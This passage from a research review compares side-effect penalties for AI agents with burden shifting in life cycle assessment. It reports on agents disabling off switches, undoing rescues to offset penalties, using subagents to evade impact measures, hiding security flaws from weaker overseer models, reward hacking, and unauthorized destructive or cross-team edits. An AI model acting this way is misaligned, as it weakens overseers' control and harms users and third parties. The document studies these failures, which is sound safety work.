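Krakovna and colleagues proved that the corrected bonus never rewards such interference in an environment without chance events, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Chance makes the problem harder. Suppose a visitor will knock over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let the visitor break the vase in that case but avoid breaking it itself in the other nine, so it needs to know which case it is in. A simulator can supply this information by replaying the same random events, but it is unclear how an agent could get it in the real world.

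In the hardest tests, an agent had to collect coins from a room full of boxes, and the quickest routes left boxes stuck against walls. The exact version of the method avoided every side effect with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that estimated the bonus could handle three boxes, and agents using it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for agents without the bonus.

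### Why these methods have no list of harms

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method do not require the designer to list what the agent should not damage. Turner and colleagues use the example of a factory robot to explain why this might work. If the robot spills paint, it hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. If it breaks an expensive machine, it hinders the production of every kind of widget the machine can make. The goal that the designers meant to specify, but didn't, is probably among those hindered. A robot that protects many arbitrary goals may therefore protect that one too.

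Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), a harm that nobody has thought of can raise the penalty if it makes enough other things harder to achieve. This is the best reply to the objection that every measure of harm leaves out some category. In a life cycle assessment, by contrast, an emission without a characterization factor adds nothing to any score.

Generality also gives people time to correct their mistakes. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does and revise it. Revising the reward helps only if the agent has not already destroyed what the better reward would have protected. The agent doesn't have to know the right goal as long as that goal stays attainable.

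This argument relies on different harms occurring together, as does the use of fossil energy as a screening indicator for products, and an optimizer may find cases where they don't. The vase world is a small example of a goal that leaves out a real loss.

General measures also involve hidden weights. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so an object's importance depends on how many states become harder to reach when the agent damages it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others. They suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would bring back the judgements of importance that life cycle assessment makes openly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the measures also concern what the agent itself could still do, which may differ from what people could do.

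### What to compare the agent with

The same measure can encourage very different behaviour depending on the baseline. Designers have mostly used three:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now but had skipped its latest action.

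The starting-state baseline makes the agent responsible for everything that changes, whoever caused it. In 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it. With the starting-state baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Agents with the inaction or stepwise baseline left it alone, because the person would have eaten the sushi whether or not the agent acted.

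The inaction baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step. In most versions of the test, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. One version of relative reachability avoided it by ignoring both reversible changes and gains, so the rescue carried no penalty.

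With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. At the next step, the baseline already includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. But comparing outcomes over a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the crash.

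Turner and colleagues illustrate how large the error can be with the example of an agent that can disable its own off switch. The only auxiliary reward is one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch before someone turns it off. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once gives a total of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with the agent being off. The remedy is to simulate several more steps of doing nothing after each option and compare the results at the end, which requires a model of the environment.

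Turner and colleagues then varied AUP one design choice at a time and recorded five kinds of bad behaviour:

| Version | Wedges a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables the off switch | Puts the rescued vase back | Stops a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with simulation | No | No | No | No | No |
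| AUP, stepwise baseline without simulation | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the penalized versions put the vase back, which the agent without a penalty never did, and another stopped the pallet. The penalty itself caused these behaviours. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains. If so, these results are better evidence about baselines than about whether to count states or goals. The two teams' findings mostly agree, although Krakovna and colleagues' agents with a starting-state baseline left the off switch alone.

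Even with simulation, the stepwise baseline has a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate in the 2020 paper. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door incurs a penalty because the simulation predicts that the vase will break, and this penalty applies whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes a broken vase. Leaving the door open therefore adds no further penalty, and the agent goes to the shop without closing it.

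Closing the door is also offsetting, but people would want the agent to do it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both desirable and undesirable offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to comparing with inaction from the start, and proposed preventing undesirable offsetting through the task reward. An agent that earns a point for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, has no reason to put it back. The designer has to state the task more carefully, but this is easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone.

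It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. A car on a winding road crashes if the agent driving it doesn't steer. The stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. Fuel credits for gas made from manure also depend on a bad default.

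### From gridworlds to SafeLife

AUP may have worked in the early gridworlds only because they were so small, with just dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. It adds an agent that can walk around, create cells and destroy them.

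The agent's task was either to build grey cells in marked places or to remove red ones. The levels also contained patterns of green cells, which the agent could easily ruin without affecting its task reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from how they would have been without the agent. Ruining one pattern typically added about four points.

Turner and colleagues let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, because random numbers for every possible screen would have been too hard for the agent to learn. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain from different situations, and then trained on the task with a penalty for changing that amount.

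The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side-effect score, as a share of the untreated agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

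AUP did least well when the agent had to remove red cells, where it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. A much cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from the start of the level, led to fewer side effects than AUP both there and in the building levels with more green cells. But agents with the crude penalty earned less reward on the task, and usually earned none in levels where yellow cells kept appearing by themselves. Comparing everything with the starting state works well when only the agent causes change.

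Adding more auxiliary rewards, which had helped in the gridworlds, made the agent worse at its task. In separate runs on the easy building levels, the agent with one auxiliary reward earned 30.9 points and had a side-effect score of 2.19. With four, it earned 9.6 points and its side-effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, its side-effect score fell to 1.27, but it earned only 0.2 points. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and could not explain it. Raising λ to 5 stopped the agent from moving.

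These runs also make the first result, a 72 per cent reduction in side effects, look less certain. The untreated agent scored 4.25 this time, so the same AUP settings on the same kind of level removed only about half of the side effects.

The experiments show that a penalty can protect something its designers never mentioned, even in a large and chaotic environment. The score covers only green cells, though, so it doesn't measure how widely the protection extends. An agent that spared the green cells by disturbing something else would have looked like a success. The choice of random reward also matters. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed view with a simpler random formula, the penalty worked well on the levels with yellow cells but prevented few side effects on most of the others.

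### Conservatism with a target

Language-model agents that write software have no practical way to calculate attainable values for dozens of random goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of AUP but replace its value functions with overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a smaller language model that reviews code. The baseline is a cautious action, a₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. The penalty adds up how differently the overseers score the proposed action and the cautious one:

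Δ(s, a) = sum over all overseers i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own rating of the action. The overseers don't have to understand the agent's plan or agree on what it should do.

The other change concerns λ, which designers of AUP agents had to choose by trial and error. Here it changes after every action:

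new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it did not, although values in between are possible. The target α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η (eta) is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen good outcomes cancel one bad one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near one in twenty.

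Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n

λ_max is the level at which the system always chooses the cautious action. If λ_max is 1 and λ starts at zero, the example's limit is 16 per cent after a hundred actions and 6.1 per cent after a thousand. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen.

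The proof has demanding assumptions, however. The cautious action must never cause a loss, and someone must observe the loss after every action. Delays and random errors in these observations weaken the bound only temporarily, but a judge who consistently overlooks some losses can leave the true rate above the target permanently. Every action except the cautious one must also receive some penalty. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same score as the cautious one, no value of λ will rule it out.

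The guarantee also covers less than AUP was meant to. Overseers may object to anything they find suspicious, but λ responds only to losses that someone has defined and measured. A harm outside that definition can continue indefinitely while the average loss stays on target.

To test the method, Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three patches for each of 300 real software issues, ranging from minimal (the cautious choice) to thorough. For about half of the issues, the model was secretly instructed to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed the patches, each with only four random files from the project for context.

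The last column of this table is a check that is not part of their study. It gives the share of issues a system would solve if it chose at random between the minimal and the most thorough patch, with the odds set to produce the same rate of flawed patches.

| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
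| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it, but much of this is due to the rule for adjusting λ, which would push the rate towards the target even with mediocre overseers. Better overseers should allow more issues to be solved at the same rate of flaws, but the gain over random choice was small, at about two issues out of 300 for the 5 per cent target. Even at the loosest of these targets, oversight reduced the share of issues solved by about two fifths, from 29 to 17.7 per cent. All the solve rates are low partly because Overman and Bayati limited how long the agent could work on each patch.

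The adjustable λ was more useful when conditions changed. In one test, the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a 5 per cent target, the system let through 6.1 per cent of flawed patches during the dangerous period, compared with 18.2 per cent for a majority vote whose threshold also adapted.

Overseers made a larger difference in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, a target of 15 per cent reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without lowering the agent's reward. A random mix of the safest and most rewarding choices would have lowered it by roughly a sixth. In a second game, a target of 10 per cent reduced the violation rate from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but also reduced the reward by about a quarter.

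Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent has to cross the grid without harming them. Over long runs, the agents took harmful steps at nearly the same rate, but the one with an adjustable λ earned 70 points of reward, while the one with a fixed λ earned 62.

In two shorter runs, one in summer and one in winter, the adjustable agent did less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 units against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), because it became less cautious when animals were scarce. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since each winter step puts fewer animals at risk and the agent explores more of the grid. But the total across the two runs was slightly higher, at 116 units against 107, so the adjustable λ moved harm from summer to winter without reducing it. The loss recorded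 only whether a step harmed any animals, so harming one counted as much as harming ten. A target for the average loss has a similar weakness with very rare catastrophes, so Overman and Bayati recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.

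## Which harms the side-effect measures miss

Penalizing an agent for some changes gives it a reason to prefer changes that the penalty does not cover. Much as in burden shifting in life cycle assessment, the harm can then move to attributes that the measure does not distinguish, to other people, to a later period, or to anyone the agent affects only through other agents.

### Attributes the measure does not distinguish

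Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that controls a chemical plant. It receives a reward for its rate of production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant. Some possible waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless and others are toxic, but a kilogram of either adds the same amount to the penalty.

A few invented numbers show how such a penalty can itself cause harm. Reaction A earns 11 points for production and releases 6 tonnes of oxygen. Reaction B earns 10 points and releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste. The totals are:

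- reaction A: 11 − 6λ
- reaction B: 10 − 2λ
- standing idle: 0

Without a penalty, the system chooses A, which harms nobody. With λ between 0.25 and 5, it switches to B, and above 5 it shuts the plant down. Protecting one attribute in the earlier three-attribute example at least preserved something of value, but here the penalty reduces harmless waste and adds toxic waste.

A designer who knows which products are toxic can weight them accordingly. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also allows such judgements, because the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing them well an open problem, since the designer may again leave something out. Without such judgements, a penalty on all change would apply even if the plant's controller found a way to capture carbon dioxide without any drawbacks.

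Existing impact measures are also difficult to apply to language-model agents. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that these measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as gridworlds, because someone must observe the state of the environment. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take on its own, which requires only a record of its actions.

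Developers can also train an agent to be careful. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small open models to use office software. They sorted the software's functions by effect and called an action destructive if nobody can undo it, such as deleting data, sending a message or moving money. The agent should propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. In 498 office tasks, a model with four billion parameters took 94 destructive actions without confirmation before training and none after.

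The same training made the model less careful in an online shop, whose tools it had never seen. There, unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 in 547 tasks to between 24 and 37, depending on the training data. No harm moved from the office to the shop within any task, so this is a failure to generalize. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. When they wrote each tool's effect into its description and varied the tool names in training, the number of unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19.

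A different change to the training data looks more like burden shifting. The 24-error version too often used tools that didn't suit the request, so Kovalenko and Redchych added examples in which the right response is to decline. The model then declined 89.6 per cent of unsuitable requests on a public benchmark, up from 75.0, but its unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop rose from 24 to 64. The new version also had the best average score on the public benchmark, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen it.

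### Other people

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) points out that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all consider only the agent's own future abilities. Harm to somebody else therefore adds to the penalty only if it also changes what the agent can do. For example, a chemical plant's controller that pollutes a river may incur no penalty for harming the people who drink from it, because the controller doesn't drink the water itself.

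Their remedy is to count other people's prospects directly. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward for the state in which it leaves the world. Leaving out discounting, its total is:

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of the others

The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". When α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. This approach also allows side effects that people welcome, as Amodei and colleagues note: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

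Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to make a box in a factory. The factory has only one key, and every step costs a point. When both agents worked at the same time, the result depended on α₂ as follows:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
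| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key but spares the second agent a loss of 90, so even a tiny weight is enough to make it return the key. A weight above 1 doesn't increase the total and only shifts an eight-point loss from the second agent to the first. In another version, where the agents worked one after the other, a large α₂ made the first agent carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second, which could have fetched them itself with the same loss of points or a smaller one.

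An agent that gives weight to other people's welfare can also shift a burden from one of them to another. In one example, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. If it also gives agent 2 a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives agent 2 a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. With equal weights, the fence would do more harm than good, because agent 1 loses 50 points and agent 3 has to take a detour to prevent a loss of 20.

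The rule for combining people's interests matters as much as the weights. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that has to choose where to leave a doll for the next agent to play with. If it maximizes the other agents' average prospects, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whichever agent is furthest away. If it counts losses but not gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of them. Environmental analysts face the same choice when they combine impact categories.

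All this depends on knowing what other people want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how an agent could learn it. People's rewards may also be on different scales, so that one person's mild annoyance counts for more than another's injury. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would like agents to consider passive processes too, such as the climate and waterways, but somebody would have to decide which outcomes for a river count as good. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach for software that searches for a sequence of actions, and defines harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

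### What people know

An agent can leave every object intact and still harm people by changing what they know or believe. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call these changes epistemic side effects. A robot that tidies a kitchen may put things where nobody can find them. Giving someone a true belief can also do harm, as when an assistant reveals a surprise party.

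Klassen and colleagues' experiments come close to testing burden shifting directly, because one of the robots considers only some of its effects on a person, while the experimenters measure the whole result. The robot prepares a meal in a small kitchen, and a person who couldn't see what it did comes in afterwards. The experiments compare three robots. The first ignores the person. The second considers the person's future reward but assumes the person can see everything, so it counts physical effects and misses effects on what the person knows. The third also takes account of what the person can observe.

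The table gives the extra cost to the person in each of five situations:

| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot counts physical effects only | Robot also counts knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
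| Expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the second row, a partial measure did slightly more harm than no measure. The utensils started in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot that counted only physical effects put everything in the right-hand cupboard. This would have shortened the walk for a person who knew where things were, but the person didn't know and looked in the corner first. The robot that ignored the person put everything in the corner because that was quickest for itself, and this happened to suit someone who wanted utensils.

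Luck explains much of that result, because the robots didn't know whether the person wanted dishes or utensils and treated both as equally likely. Across the two cases, counting physical effects reduced the person's average loss from 3.5 points to 0.5. The partial measure was therefore worth having, although it made one person worse off.

The last two rows show harm that the partial measure missed. Both of the less careful robots knocked over the warning sign, and the person slipped. They also left a cupboard open, and the person saw the expired food and ate it. The third robot walked round the sign and closed the cupboard, at a small loss to itself.

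Even the third robot has no reason to avoid creating a false belief that leaves the person no worse off, though some people would object to that. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. An agent in the real world would have to infer what people believe, and beliefs are harder to observe than a broken vase.

### After the task

Measures based on discounted values give little weight to distant harm. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss that begins in a hundred steps counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of the same loss beginning now. With a factor of 0.996, it counts for about two thirds as much, but a loss that begins in a thousand steps counts for less than 2 per cent. A designer can raise the factor more, but then the agent has to predict its effects further ahead.

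To catch delayed harm, Turner and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that jumps can't prepare to land in this simulation. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. This might also help with the open door that lets the wind knock over a vase, because the agent would be penalized for opening the door only if it was going to leave it open.

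Prediction is harder still where small actions have large effects. If every movement changes next month's weather, any action leads to a very different world than inaction would. A strong penalty on that difference stops the agent from acting, while a weak one may fail to prevent serious harm, because the measure does not distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures, but they knew of no working version of this approach.

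An agent can also cause harm after it collects its reward. To stop an agent from undoing its work, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding it for every step in which the result lasts. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks in this proposal. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the result. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal model to forbid the agent to undo the consequences of its goal, while letting it reverse everything else it did.

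The method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues has a different problem with time. The agent's reward includes other people's prospects only once it finishes, so if those prospects are bad, it can avoid the loss by never finishing. They prove that the agent will finish if every step carries a penalty, future rewards are not discounted and finishing is always possible.

Repairing damage after prevention fails can do new harm. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that installs a malicious software update, which uses the computer to attack other machines. The agent could cut the network connection, restore a backup or wipe the disk. These options differ in how much they disrupt the user's work and how likely the problem is to return.

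Li and colleagues derived eight qualities of a good repair from people's comments on such plans. One is avoiding "side harms", new harms that the repair causes. Others include speed, focus and long-term resolution. They then collected 1,130 pairwise comparisons of plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough and did less to prevent harm in the long term. An agent that learns from these preferences may therefore leave more of the risk for later. Two people who rated the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance.

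Li and colleagues trained a small model on the comparisons and used it to choose among ten plans proposed by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a statistical model, they estimate that across 50 test scenarios people would prefer the resulting repairs to those of the unaided agent 67 per cent of the time. This figure measures overall preference, so it doesn't show whether the chosen repairs caused fewer side harms.

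### Through helpers

An agent that can build or instruct other agents can have large effects while its own abilities hardly change. If it creates a helper that can alter the surroundings freely, the AUP penalty stays small as long as what the agent itself could achieve stays about the same. The same applies to relative reachability. Turner and Multicore note in *Impact Regularization*, an overview of the field, that such subagents can get round current measures.

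A designer could try to measure what the agent and its helpers can do together, but it is hard to decide what counts as a helper. A helper might be a copy of the agent on another computer, a program that someone else wrote, or a person who follows the agent's advice. An analyst deciding how far to trace a product's suppliers has a similar problem, although suppliers do not usually arrange themselves to fall outside the study, as an agent might arrange its helpers to fall outside the measure.

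In the subagent argument, an agent works around its penalty. Agents can also cause harm through one another when they have no penalty to avoid, simply because they are helpful. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied this in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, using language models that write software.

### Favours at an absent team's expense

In tests by Choudhury and colleagues, two agents share a code repository. Each has its own tasks and can edit only its own files. An agent that needs a change to a file it doesn't own is supposed to ask a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer stops responding, and one agent, the requester, can't finish its tasks without changes to the other's files. The owner of those files can make the changes, although nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing by doing so. The researchers call such an unreviewed change a favour.

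The repository also contains services that belong to absent teams, which have no agent in the conversation. In some tasks, the obvious way to help a requester breaks one of these services. For example, a requester needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits everyone to 100. If the owner raises the shared limit, it changes for every service. Creating a separate setting for the requester would work just as well and harm nobody. Every one of these tasks has a safe solution, so the owner can help the requester without harming the absent team. The agents can't see the damage, because it appears only in hidden tests.

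Across four models, 59 per cent of the runs included at least one favour, and 44 per cent of the favours in trap tasks harmed an absent team. The models differed widely:

| Model | Harmful share of favours after harmless warm-up tasks | After warm-up tasks with traps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 1.4% |

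In the warm-up tasks with traps, the reviewer was still present and rejected harmful changes. Just two such tasks made later favours much safer for three of the models. Claude's favours were almost always safe anyway.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies on GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests just to the reviewer reduced favours only from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, because owners still read the requests in the shared channel and acted on them. The harmful share stayed at about 44 per cent. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed eliminated favours and the resulting harm, but while the reviewer was gone, the requester then completed none of its tasks. Keeping the reviewer available throughout also eliminated favours, and it raised the requester's success rate from 54 to 93 per cent.

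Two other remedies still allowed favours. The first was a penalty of 10 points for each agent whenever an absent team's test failed, equal to what an agent earned for passing one of its own tests. The second was feedback without any loss of points. After each task, the agents learned which of the absent teams' tests had failed and which changed files were responsible, and were instructed to take this into account. A more detailed version also identified the exact item in the file.

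Each condition covered 200 trap tasks. The two columns of counts follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Detailed feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

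The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly because the agents made safer choices, such as adding a separate setting instead of changing a shared one. If they had merely done fewer favours of the same kind, the harmful ones would have fallen only from 68 to about 62. Part of the reduction did come from agents doing fewer favours, so requesters succeeded less often. In one case the owner withheld a favour that had been safe without the penalty.

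Detailed feedback left about as many harmful favours as the penalty did, but 31 more safe ones. It's hard to know how much the loss of points contributed, because the agents under the penalty also learned after each task how many of the absent teams' tests had failed.

A harmful favour moves a burden from the requester to the absent team. Choudhury and colleagues penalized failures in the absent teams' tests and found that this harm fell. But they measured harm with the same tests, so they could not have detected harm that moved somewhere else.

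In one of the paper's examples, the burden may have shifted to cost, which none of the tests measured. A requester needed a larger share of a message queue's capacity. Without the penalty, the owner gave it a larger share of the existing 1,200 messages per second, which slowed the other services. With the penalty, the owner also raised the total to 1,680, so no service slowed down and every test passed. This only required editing a number in a file in the simulation, but a real company would have to pay for 40 per cent more capacity.

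## Whether the lessons of life cycle assessment apply to AI agents

Any claim that designers of AI agents can learn from LCA depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Improving the indicators that people count sometimes worsens others that they don't.
2. This happens when a partial list of goals meets shared resources, and neither of those is peculiar to the environment.
3. AI agents also pursue partial lists of goals and draw on shared resources.
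4. A measure that covers only part of what matters can therefore move harm as well as reduce it.
5. The safeguards of LCA would help people notice when an agent does this.

The first premise is well supported. The others need more defence, and the fifth needs the most.

### Products that nobody optimized

Ethanol, Swedish jet fuel and German energy systems all provide examples of the first premise. It says only "sometimes", because co-benefits are common too.

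One objection is that most products are not designed to improve their LCA scores. Engineers design a carrier bag to be cheap and strong, and an analyst scores it afterwards. But training repeatedly adjusts an agent to raise its reward, so evidence about bags may be of little use for understanding agents.

Some of the LCA evidence does involve an optimizer. In the German and American energy studies, a computer model searched for the best system under a carbon limit, and burdens still shifted. These studies are a small part of the LCA literature, but they should count most in a comparison with AI. They don't show that a stricter limit always shifts more burdens, since the stricter American target shifted fewer. LCA studies can establish that burden shifting happens under optimization, but not how often an agent would cause it.

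### Trades and mistakes

The theorems about partial objectives support the second premise because they require only that the objective leave out some attribute and that the attributes draw on shared resources. An agent's resources include its steps, its computing time, and its user's money and patience.

Training can also favour whatever earns points most easily. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate points for correct answers, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format, with correctness the hardest to earn. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the agent's training score rose while its accuracy on questions held back from training fell from about 26.8 to 19.9. The training score already included correctness, so the fault lay in how it combined the three components.

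Neth argues that AI systems that pursue a proxy are more worrying than people who do, partly because developers often train these systems under heavy optimization pressure. A system used worldwide also repeats the same failure wherever it runs.

But many side effects of current agents involve no trade-off. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks, such as answering email and moving meetings. The agents completed 89.2 per cent of the tasks, and in 15.2 per cent of runs they made a change the user had not authorized. More than half of those runs involved an ambiguous request. For example, when asked to forward a colleague's email and two had the same subject line, the agent picked one instead of asking.

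Forwarding the wrong email doesn't free any resources for the agent's task. If training teaches the agent to check first, the harm will probably decrease without shifting elsewhere. The third premise is therefore strongest for agents under heavy pressure to raise a score, and weak for careless mistakes. But even fixing carelessness can cause a problem elsewhere, as when an agent asks so many questions that it wastes its user's time.

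### Agents that adapt

An AI agent searches through many more possible actions than a product designer does, and it may learn what its evaluators measure, whereas a refinery does not look for gaps in an analyst's list of impacts. These differences make the fourth premise more plausible, because a wider search is more likely to find a harm that the agent is not penalized for. They make the fifth less plausible, because a safeguard that works on a passive product may fail against an agent that adapts to it.

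People already adapt to LCA. Companies can choose favourable weights, for example, and farms could store manure badly to earn a fuel credit. But this takes years, whereas an agent can adapt during a single training run. An agent's evaluators therefore need a set of measurements that plays no part in training, and LCA mostly lacks an equivalent.

### Kilograms and impacts

The categories of LCA rest on physical quantities, such as the mass of nitrate, that don't depend on who measures them. An agent's "impact", however, depends on what the designer compares the result with. The usual comparison is with the agent doing nothing, which Krakovna acknowledged on the AXRP podcast is hard to define in the real world.

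This objection is right about general measures of impact, but it applies less to particular harms, many of which can be counted just as nitrate can. For every change an agent makes, *Task Success Is Not Enough* records the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed and whether the change reached anyone outside the organization. This record is much like the inventory in an LCA, but the benchmark has no equivalent of characterization factors. It shows whether the user authorized a change but not how much harm the change did, so an unwanted comment on a ticket counts as much as a confidential email sent to a stranger.

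LCA is also less purely physical than the objection suggests, since toxicity scores and consequential assessments both depend on models. The comparison is sound for inventories, but it gets weaker as either field moves from counting changes to judging them.

### A penalty on long answers

The closest AI counterpart to burden shifting comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

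reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100

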